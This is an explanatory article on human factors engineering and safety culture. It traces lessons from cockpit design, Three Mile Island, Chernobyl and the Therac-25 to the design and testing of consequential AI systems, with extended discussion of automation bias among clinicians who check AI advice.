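# Human factors engineering and safety culture in the design of consequential AI systems

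## What are human factors engineering and safety culture?

Human factors engineering is the practice of designing equipment, tasks and procedures to fit human abilities and limits, and testing the result with real users. It took shape during the Second World War, when psychologists began to study the equipment used by pilots and tank crews. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety against other aims, such as output or deadlines. The term came into use in 1986, after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Both have a long history in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and engineers and regulators now apply them to AI systems whose failures can injure people or cause widespread damage.

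### Pilot error and cockpit design

During World War II, American military aircraft, especially the B-17 bomber, often crashed on landing. The planes worked as intended and the pilots were well trained, so the crashes were attributed to pilot error. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, traced them to the design of the cockpit. As Walsh recounts in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022), the B-17's controls for the flaps and the landing gear were nearly indistinguishable, sat side by side, and were used one after the other. Pilots under stress retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps.

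Chapanis supported this explanation by comparing the B-17 with the C-47, a transport aircraft whose two controls were separated and worked in different ways. C-47 pilots did not retract their wheels after landing. If carelessness were the cause, pilots of both aircraft would presumably have made the mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the B-17's landing-gear lever and a wedge to its flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, and the confusion almost disappeared.

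Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who joined the same laboratory later, gathered reports of such errors through interviews and written accounts. In 1947 they analysed 460 errors in the use of cockpit controls. Pilots had used the wrong control, adjusted the right one badly, forgotten one, or been unable to reach it. Fitts and Jones concluded that practically every pilot sometimes made such mistakes, regardless of skill or experience. Engineers had customarily been held responsible for equipment failures, and the people in charge of selection and training for pilots' errors. Fitts and Jones assigned a large share of the pilots' errors to the engineers as well.

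Their companion study, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments. In 36 of them, the pilot misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. In another 47, he read an instrument backwards, so his correction made matters worse. Fitts (1947), in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, reprints an airman's story about a cadet whose instructor had told him to bail out if his aircraft was still spinning at 3,000 feet. The cadet misread 13,000 feet on the altimeter as 3,000 and jumped.

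Stories like these are limited as evidence because they leave out the flights on which nothing went wrong, and pilots may blame their instruments for their own mistakes. The experiments in Fitts's volume are stronger evidence. Joseph Weitz, a psychologist at the air force's school of aviation medicine, had people pull one of four levers in response to patterns of coloured lights, and then changed the levers' positions. When all the handles looked alike, scores fell well below those of a comparison group whose levers had not moved. When each handle had its own shape and colour, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. When Weitz hid the levers behind a screen, moving them also hurt the performance of people with shaped handles, but they still made fewer errors than people with identical ones. Fitts concluded from results like these that minor changes to equipment frequently improve an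 operator's performance more than months of intensive training or careful selection.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a mechanical fault started an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open was off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor suffered severe damage. The control room was hard to read even in normal operation. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, alarms sounded or flashed many times an hour among many panels of red, green, amber and white lights.

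The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), found more fundamental causes than the operator error that some investigators blamed: poor training, procedures that could be read as recommending the very actions that did the damage, and shortcomings in the design of the control room. The commissioners agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But they also found a gap in how engineers had analysed risk. Regulators and industry had planned for the worst possible equipment failure, the break of a huge pipe, which unfolds so fast that only automatic equipment can deal with it. Small failures happen much more often and can unfold slowly enough that the outcome depends on the people in the control room. The analysts had assumed that those people could only improve matters.

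The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had its own inquiry group investigate how much the control room's design, along with training and emergency procedures, had caused the operators' errors. Chapanis had asked a similar question about the B-17.

The president's commissioners had called above all for a change of attitudes. Seven years later, on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. In their first report on the accident, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, used the term "safety culture" for the attitudes that safety requires. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), they defined it, in paraphrase, as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that safety problems at a nuclear plant get the attention they deserve, ahead of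 everything else. The advisers expected every organisation to reply that it already did this, and they added that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

Their definition describes an ideal, which an organisation either meets or fails to meet. The looser sense, in which every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad, is more useful for comparing organisations. The term soon spread beyond nuclear power. In the foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG-15* (2002), the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called it a vital element in discussions of safety in many industries. The agency's later wording of the definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, no longer mentions nuclear plants.

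The advisers also changed their minds about the accident itself. Their 1986 report followed a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and withdrew some of the charges against the operators. One of these was that the operators had broken a ban on running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, when no such ban had existed. The advisers still thought the crew had acted badly, but they now also found deficient safety culture among the reactor's designers and regulators.

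### Slips, latent conditions and layers of defence

A slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention, as when a pilot reaches for the flaps but raises the wheels instead. Slips tend to happen in plain view moments before an accident, which is one reason investigators are tempted to stop at them. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing or management that goes unnoticed until it combines with other events to cause an accident. James Reason, the British psychologist who made the idea famous, has said that Chernobyl stimulated his interest in such causes, according to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*.

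The control rods at Chernobyl were a latent condition of the purest kind. Control rods soak up the neutrons that keep a reactor's chain reaction going, so dropping them into the core ought to shut the reactor down. In this type of reactor most rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath them. When a rod was all the way up, a column of water stood below the graphite, and water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the way, and the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly sped up. The fault mattered little in normal running. On the night of the accident the operators had pulled nearly all the rods out, and when the emergency shutdown sent them back in, it probably helped to destroy the reactor. (The IAEA advisers thought this the most likely account, and allowed that nobody may ever know for certain.)

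Reason pictured an organisation's defences, such as sound design, trained staff, clear procedures and working alarms, as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Every slice has holes. A slip opens a hole for a moment, while a latent condition can keep one open for years. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

Adding layers of defense can greatly reduce the number of dangerous events that get through, but the main weakness of layers is that a single problem can disable them all. Suppose that three layers each miss one dangerous event in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three miss only one event in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if a single latent condition, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, disables all three in one case out of a thousand, at least one event in a thousand gets through, which is a thousand times as many. A manager can therefore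 learn little from the number of layers without some idea of what they have in common.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies the safety of software-controlled systems, objects to any model that treats an accident as a chain of events. She argues, as *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports, that investigators who follow such chains tend to stop at isolated technical faults and operator errors and overlook the conditions that produced them. Her objection partly applies to Reason's model, which still describes an accident as one barrier failing after another. But his model also includes latent conditions, which are much of what Leveson wants investigators to look for.

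They often go unnoticed in the gap between work as planned (the job as managers and designers imagine it) and work as done (the job as people actually perform it). Walsh uses this gap to explain what Fitts and Jones had discovered about pilots. At Chernobyl, the plan required the crew to keep a minimum reserve of control in the core, equivalent to 15 rods. The computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes each time, while controlling the reactor at low power could require as many as 1,000 manipulations an hour. The crew also seem not to have known that the reserve affected the reactor's stability, which was one of the two reasons it mattered.

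The gap does not excuse everything the crew did. When they could not reach the 700 megawatts their test required, they changed the test and ran it at 200, and the IAEA's advisers faulted them for not stopping to think.

### Consequential AI systems

An AI system, together with its users and procedures, is consequential if its failure can cause serious harm. The severity of the harm depends on how the system is used. The same language model can do little damage when drafting party invitations but a great deal in a hospital or a benefits office.

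Such systems are also complex in a sense Dobbe takes from systems theory. Their parts interact too closely for engineers to understand the whole by studying each part alone, but not randomly enough for engineers to rely on statistics instead. A system's surroundings matter as much as its parts. At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University gave the example of the company Cruise, which expanded its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them sufficiently on articulated buses. She concluded that nobody should assume a system built for one setting will work in another.

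Dobbe therefore defines an AI system to include the technical artefact, the people who work with it, and the institutions around them. The reason to include all three is that investigators often cannot explain the harm from the software alone. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a system that classified people by risk, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and many lost their homes or cars. A more accurate model would presumably have led to fewer false accusations. But on Dobbe's analysis, the system also had faults outside the model, because it took no account of what a false accusation does to a household and gave families no proper way to contest one.

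The developer belongs inside the system boundary too, because it controls things the user cannot change, such as how long a car lets its driver stop paying attention. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the United States, found errors by both drivers, but also found that the car's automation could not identify a crossing lorry and that Tesla's design let the driver disengage for long periods and rely too much on the automation. Such over-reliance is close to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

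A system's users also include people who don't operate it. New Zealand's aviation regulator, the CAA, asks designers to consider everyone who deals with a system, including the people who clean or assess it. For an AI system, that would include the staff who update the model and its data, a job that Cummings considers a major and neglected source of risk.

### Where the two fields meet

Design determines which errors are easy to make, but whether anyone acts on the warning signs depends on culture. At the same workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people from voicing safety concerns. In both reactor accidents, however, somebody had raised the concern. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor's steam system, noted that operators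 in an earlier, similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company in the strongest terms to send operators clear instructions, but according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, no new instructions followed.

In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania discovered that the control rods could speed up the reaction they were meant to stop. The chief design engineer told the other plants with the same type of reactor and said he would correct the design. He did not, and the plants did not adopt the interim precautions he had recommended. The IAEA advisers wrote that there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never occur. In 1986, the crew at Chernobyl created almost exactly those conditions.

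## Why do people miss the mistakes of an AI system they supervise?

A common safeguard for a consequential AI system is to have a person check its output. People often miss the mistakes, for reasons that engineers knew about long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator keeps the hardest part of the old job, gets less practice at it, and now also has to monitor a machine that nearly always works.

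### How supervision fails

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Supervising an AI system becomes more like this task as the system becomes more reliable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of a model that helps pathologists interpret lung tissue. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about one in 44. Some supervisors stop watching altogether, as the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 did.

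Experiments rarely capture this effect, because researchers studying errors have to include plenty of them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from a group of women half of whom had cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less when it usually works. This is partly sensible, since a doctor with a full waiting room should spend less time checking a reliable tool than an unreliable one. But she can't tell in advance which cases the tool will get wrong, so she checks those less as well. A complacent radiologist doesn't look closely at the scan, whereas one with automation bias looks, sees that something is off, and sides with the machine anyway. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman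 and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military explained both as problems of how people allocate their attention.

The resulting errors come in two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission are probably harder to catch because the clinician has nothing on the screen to disagree with.

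A supervisor can also lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who do a task by hand pick up this knowledge as they work, but someone who takes over from a machine has to reconstruct it, often in an emergency. Watching the controls closely isn't enough to prevent this. The operators at Three Mile Island were looking at their panel when they concluded that the open valve was shut. A programmer who approves an AI agent's actions one by one may likewise find each of them harmless without knowing their combined effect.

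### What a second check is worth

Suppose an AI system misses 5% of cancers and a radiologist working independently misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of cancers are missed by both (0.05 × 0.10). Out of 10,000 cancers, the system misses 500, and the radiologist catches 450 of those.

Now suppose the radiologist sees the system's verdict and accepts 80% of its misses. Together they miss 4% (0.05 × 0.80), eight times as many as before, and the radiologist catches only 100 of the system's 500 misses. A hospital could report that "every scan is checked by a radiologist" under either arrangement.

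The 0.5% is optimistic even for a radiologist who never sees the system's verdict, because faint tumours are hard for both people and software to detect. The 4% is also optimistic, because it ignores that the radiologist can overrule the system when it is right. If she dismisses 2% of the cancers it found, the pair loses another 1.9% (0.95 × 0.02) and misses 5.9% in total. That is worse than the system alone, which misses 5%, but still much better than the radiologist alone, who misses 10%.

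### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest tests of how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

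Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced ones fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists would presumably have made some of these errors without the wrong suggestion, since they also got about a fifth wrong when the suggestion was right. Users might also stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. But the experiment used no actual model, so better models haven't made its results obsolete.

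Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound recommendations, so the drop was presumably larger on the three with planted errors.

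Some studies report far lower rates of automation bias, partly because they divide by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and there was no mistake to accept. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%, and right advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29. Similarly, in the lung pathology trial, readers adopted a harmful AI error in 0.2% of observations. The rate that matters for judging a human check is the share of the AI's mistakes that get past the human. In the lung trial, that was 12 of the 120 cases in which the model was wrong, or about one in ten.

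Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured a related rate. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the answer of an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, and let them revise. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. The physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these, or 35%. An acceptance rate of 80% therefore seems to be at the high end, where people are inexperienced and have learned to trust the advice.

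In most of these studies, experience helps people catch the AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulging blood vessel) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false alarms. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. However, there were only a few readers at each level, and Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

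The most encouraging result about expertise comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Wrong AI predictions made the lay people much less accurate but hardly affected the physicians. However, the physicians had a much harder task, with free choice among hundreds of diseases, and their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI. Bad advice therefore had few correct answers to overturn, and the experiment can't show that physicians would resist it on cases they normally get right. The researchers also gave the harder task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, so expertise probably does protect people to some extent.

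### Do people lose the skill to check?

Loss of skill takes months or years, so a one-hour experiment can't detect it. Colonoscopy offers a better test because some endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, use software that marks possible polyps on the live video, and hospitals record how often each doctor finds something.

*Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopies. The researchers counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors seemed to have come to rely on the software and to search less well without it. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload could have changed over the same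 period.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in the inexperienced group.

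This doesn't refute the Polish result. The order of the phases was fixed, three of the novices did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a drop of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The two studies also counted different things. People who learn with AI from the start may fare differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees taught with the software later performed better colonoscopies, but they compared only six endoscopists. It is still unclear whether AI causes a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy.

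### Testing the remedies

#### Explanations

People often don't catch more of an AI system's mistakes when it explains itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, visual explanations did not eliminate the resulting loss of accuracy. In Xu's experiment, written explanations from GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images, made lay people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. For people who saw only the prediction and the system's confidence in it, the rise was 8.6 points and the fall was 14.6.

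People may miss an AI system's mistakes because its answers are hard to check. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch (*AI Watchdog*, 2026). A lay person can check an explanation that shows the path through a maze by tracing it, but has no similar way to check a fluent paragraph about the irregular border of a mole.

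Physicians should be able to check citations, and those in Chanda's study did use them. When the assistant was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to the correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Questions may also be harder when the literature appears to support a wrong answer. Still, when the assistant is wrong, a physician who checks a citation and misreads it as support is worse off than one who distrusts the answer from the start.

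The form of an explanation also matters, though it is hard to say how much. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without help from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Neither a bare diagnosis nor a ranked list of five possibilities produced a statistically significant gain. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists accepted it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 25% to 31% for a bare diagnosis and 30% for step-by-step reasoning.

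However, GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%) or when the first entry in its list was counted (65%). When all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning brought no significant benefit, so part of the gain may have come from better advice rather than better checking. A cleaner comparison, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a modest benefit. Seventy-six dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

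#### Confidence displays

The lay people in Xu's comparison group saw the system's confidence next to each prediction, but wrong predictions still lowered their scores by 14.6 points. Another kind of display did better in the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In that trial, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again planted errors in three. Half the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

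The traffic light probably helped because its rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, which gave physicians a second opinion as well as a warning. A system's confidence in its own answer adds much less, because a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The benefit would presumably shrink if the other models tended to make the same mistakes.

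#### Making people commit first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes users think before they accept a recommendation. It might make them wait for the AI's answer, or record their own judgement before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance. The benefit was largest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may have needed it least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. This matters because annoyed users look for ways around a safeguard.

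Later results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Xu and colleagues varied whether people saw the AI's suggestion before or after making their own judgement. Those who saw it first did worse when it was wrong, but overall final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Xu nevertheless recommends that clinicians think for themselves first. That advice makes sense if the harm from the AI's mistakes outweighs the benefits people lose by trusting it less, but the experiment doesn't show that thinking first makes people more accurate on average.

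In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 clinicians did better when they saw an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. The AI was a custom version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect one of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most directly, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

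The trial also revealed a problem with using the AI for a second opinion. Clinicians who went first typed their diagnoses into the system before it produced its own. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The clinician's diagnoses had apparently influenced the AI's. To get two independent judgements, a designer has to hide each party's answer from the other until both have finished.

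#### Training

The 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. There was no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. Years of practice in the medical task itself seem to protect people better than a short course about AI, which is a problem for any plan to use AI where experienced people are scarce. Similarly, the lay people in Xu's study who deferred completely to the AI had been less accurate to begin with (65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest).

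### When people and AI do better together

These experiments can be criticized for focusing on the AI's mistakes, and often planting them, when most of its advice is good. In Chanda's study, the assistant led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Everett's clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone and did better with AI, whether they saw its answer before or after forming their own. A hospital that removed the assistant because of automation bias would make its doctors less accurate.

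The objection is right about people who would otherwise work alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without it. But people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in more than 100 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, with a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations.

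The newer estimate of the shortfall comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI by itself. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also makes the standard slightly too high, because luck affects which one scores higher. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the basic result is more credible because two largely separate bodies of research agree on it.

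In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know the task better than the AI can tell which of its suggestions to ignore, while those who know it less well reject good suggestions and accept bad ones. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* fits this pattern. Fifty physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett's clinicians came closer to their AI's score of 87%, using a system that compared their analysis with the AI's and pointed out disagreements.

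Companies have since replaced most of the models in these trials, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1, with much stronger ones, so the scores for AI alone are out of date and people are probably the better partner on fewer tasks now. There is less reason to think people have become better at noticing a machine's mistakes, which are now rarer and may be harder to spot. Average accuracy also isn't the only reason to keep a person involved. The pooled experiments give trivial and fatal errors equal weight, but the supervisor of a consequential system is there largely to prevent fatal ones.

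Dividing the work may be better than having a person review everything. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that gave people and AI different parts of a task did better, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two performed better alone. This is a correlation across very different experiments, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis to test. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening divided the work this way, using AI to sort mammograms into those to be read by one radiologist and those to be read by two.

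## How does medicine design and test AI tools around their users?

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the United States and Canada, some of whom died. The machine could fire a weak electron beam at the patient, or a much stronger beam at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. If an operator chose the wrong mode and corrected it within a few seconds, a software fault could make the machine fire the strong beam with no target in the way. The screen then showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. Such messages appeared often and usually meant nothing serious, so operators had learned to press the key and continue. One operator gave her patient a second overdose this way. An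 earlier model had physical interlocks that stopped the beam when the settings didn't match, but the Therac-25's designers relied on software to do this.

### From the user to the finished design

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, describes how manufacturers should look for such problems. Its advice is not legally binding. The international counterpart, the standard IEC 62366-1, uses the name "usability engineering" for much the same process. *IEC 62366 Usability Engineering for Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026) lists its main parts, including a file that documents the work, "formative" tests of early designs and a "summative" test of the final one. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026 for the first time in ten years. The revision brought the vocabulary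 closer to the standard's and left the FDA's core expectations unchanged, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

Suppose a company is developing an AI tool that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company would begin by describing the users, where they work, and everything they see, hear or touch when using the tool. The users include the nurse who receives the warning, the doctor she calls, and the technician who sets the score at which the tool raises an alarm. The setting might be a noisy ward at night, where other equipment is beeping.

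Next, the company breaks the use of the tool into tasks. In the FDA's example, the user of a blood glucose meter inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. For each task, the analysts ask what people could get wrong, why, and what harm would follow. Only the first few tasks involve handling the meter. With a sepsis warning, almost all the work is interpreting and deciding, so testing whether nurses can find the right button would miss most of what could go wrong.

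Some of these tasks are critical, meaning that doing them wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care. Engineers usually rate a risk by both its severity and its probability, but here the FDA puts severity first because the probability of a user's error is hard to estimate in advance, and many errors surprise analysts when they first see them. Responding to a sepsis warning would be a critical task. Noticing a sick patient for whom the tool had raised no alarm would presumably be one too, though a company that listed only the tasks on the screen could easily overlook it.

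The company then tests early designs, which can be as simple as a mock-up. Participants may think aloud as they work, and the company's own employees may take part, though they know the product too well to be typical users. These tests are useful mainly because the design is still easy to change.

When a test reveals a problem, the best remedy is to design it out, for example by giving two tubes different connectors so that nobody can swap them. The next best is a protective measure in the device, such as an interlock or an alert. Warnings in the manual and training come last because they depend on people remembering them. Restoring the Therac-25's interlocks would have done more good than explaining Malfunction 54 better. The FDA's examples of designing out a problem include automating a task that people tend to get wrong. That makes sense for a calculation, but automating a judgement replaces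 one critical task with another, which is noticing when the machine's output is wrong.

The last step is a validation test of the final design. The participants must resemble the real users and perform every critical task in realistic conditions, with only the training that real users would get. Some time should pass between the training and the test, since people forget. The testers must not help, and they must not ask participants to think aloud, because users don't do that at work. They record close calls as well as errors, and afterwards ask each participant what happened.

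In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. In interviews, they say the on-screen options confused them, and two participants who made no mistake say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and the error disappears. The FDA does not accept a promise to fix such a fault in the next version, nor a promise to train users better without evidence that the training works.

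Redesign can't fix every error. In another example, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, even though they have read the warning and understand the risk. The FDA would accept the remaining risk in this case, because further redesign probably wouldn't change their habits and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger of infection.

### What a test with 15 users can show

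The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a tool for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. If a fault causes 20% of users to make a mistake, the probability that all 15 participants in a group avoid it is 0.8^15, or about 4%, so the test has about a 96% chance of revealing the fault. That chance falls to 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%, for a fault that affects 5% of users, and to about 14% for one that affects 1%.

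The company would need 59 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing the 5% fault at least once, and 299 for the 1% fault. If 15 people use a device without error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 18%. A hospital with hundreds of nurses would soon discover the rarer faults while treating patients.

The FDA bases its minimum on an experiment Faulkner published in 2003, in which 60 people with varying experience used the same software. Random samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and at least 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average but sometimes only 55%. These figures are slightly too high, because the known problems exclude any that none of the 60 people encountered. The FDA warns that formulas like 1 − 0.8^15 rest on unrealistic assumptions, including that every user is equally likely to run into a given problem.

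It also argues that the test is meant to find which part of the design caused an error, rather than to measure how often people err. One participant who can explain her mistake may be enough for that. This is a good defence of small tests for improving a design, but a weaker one when a manufacturer offers a clean result as evidence that a device is safe.

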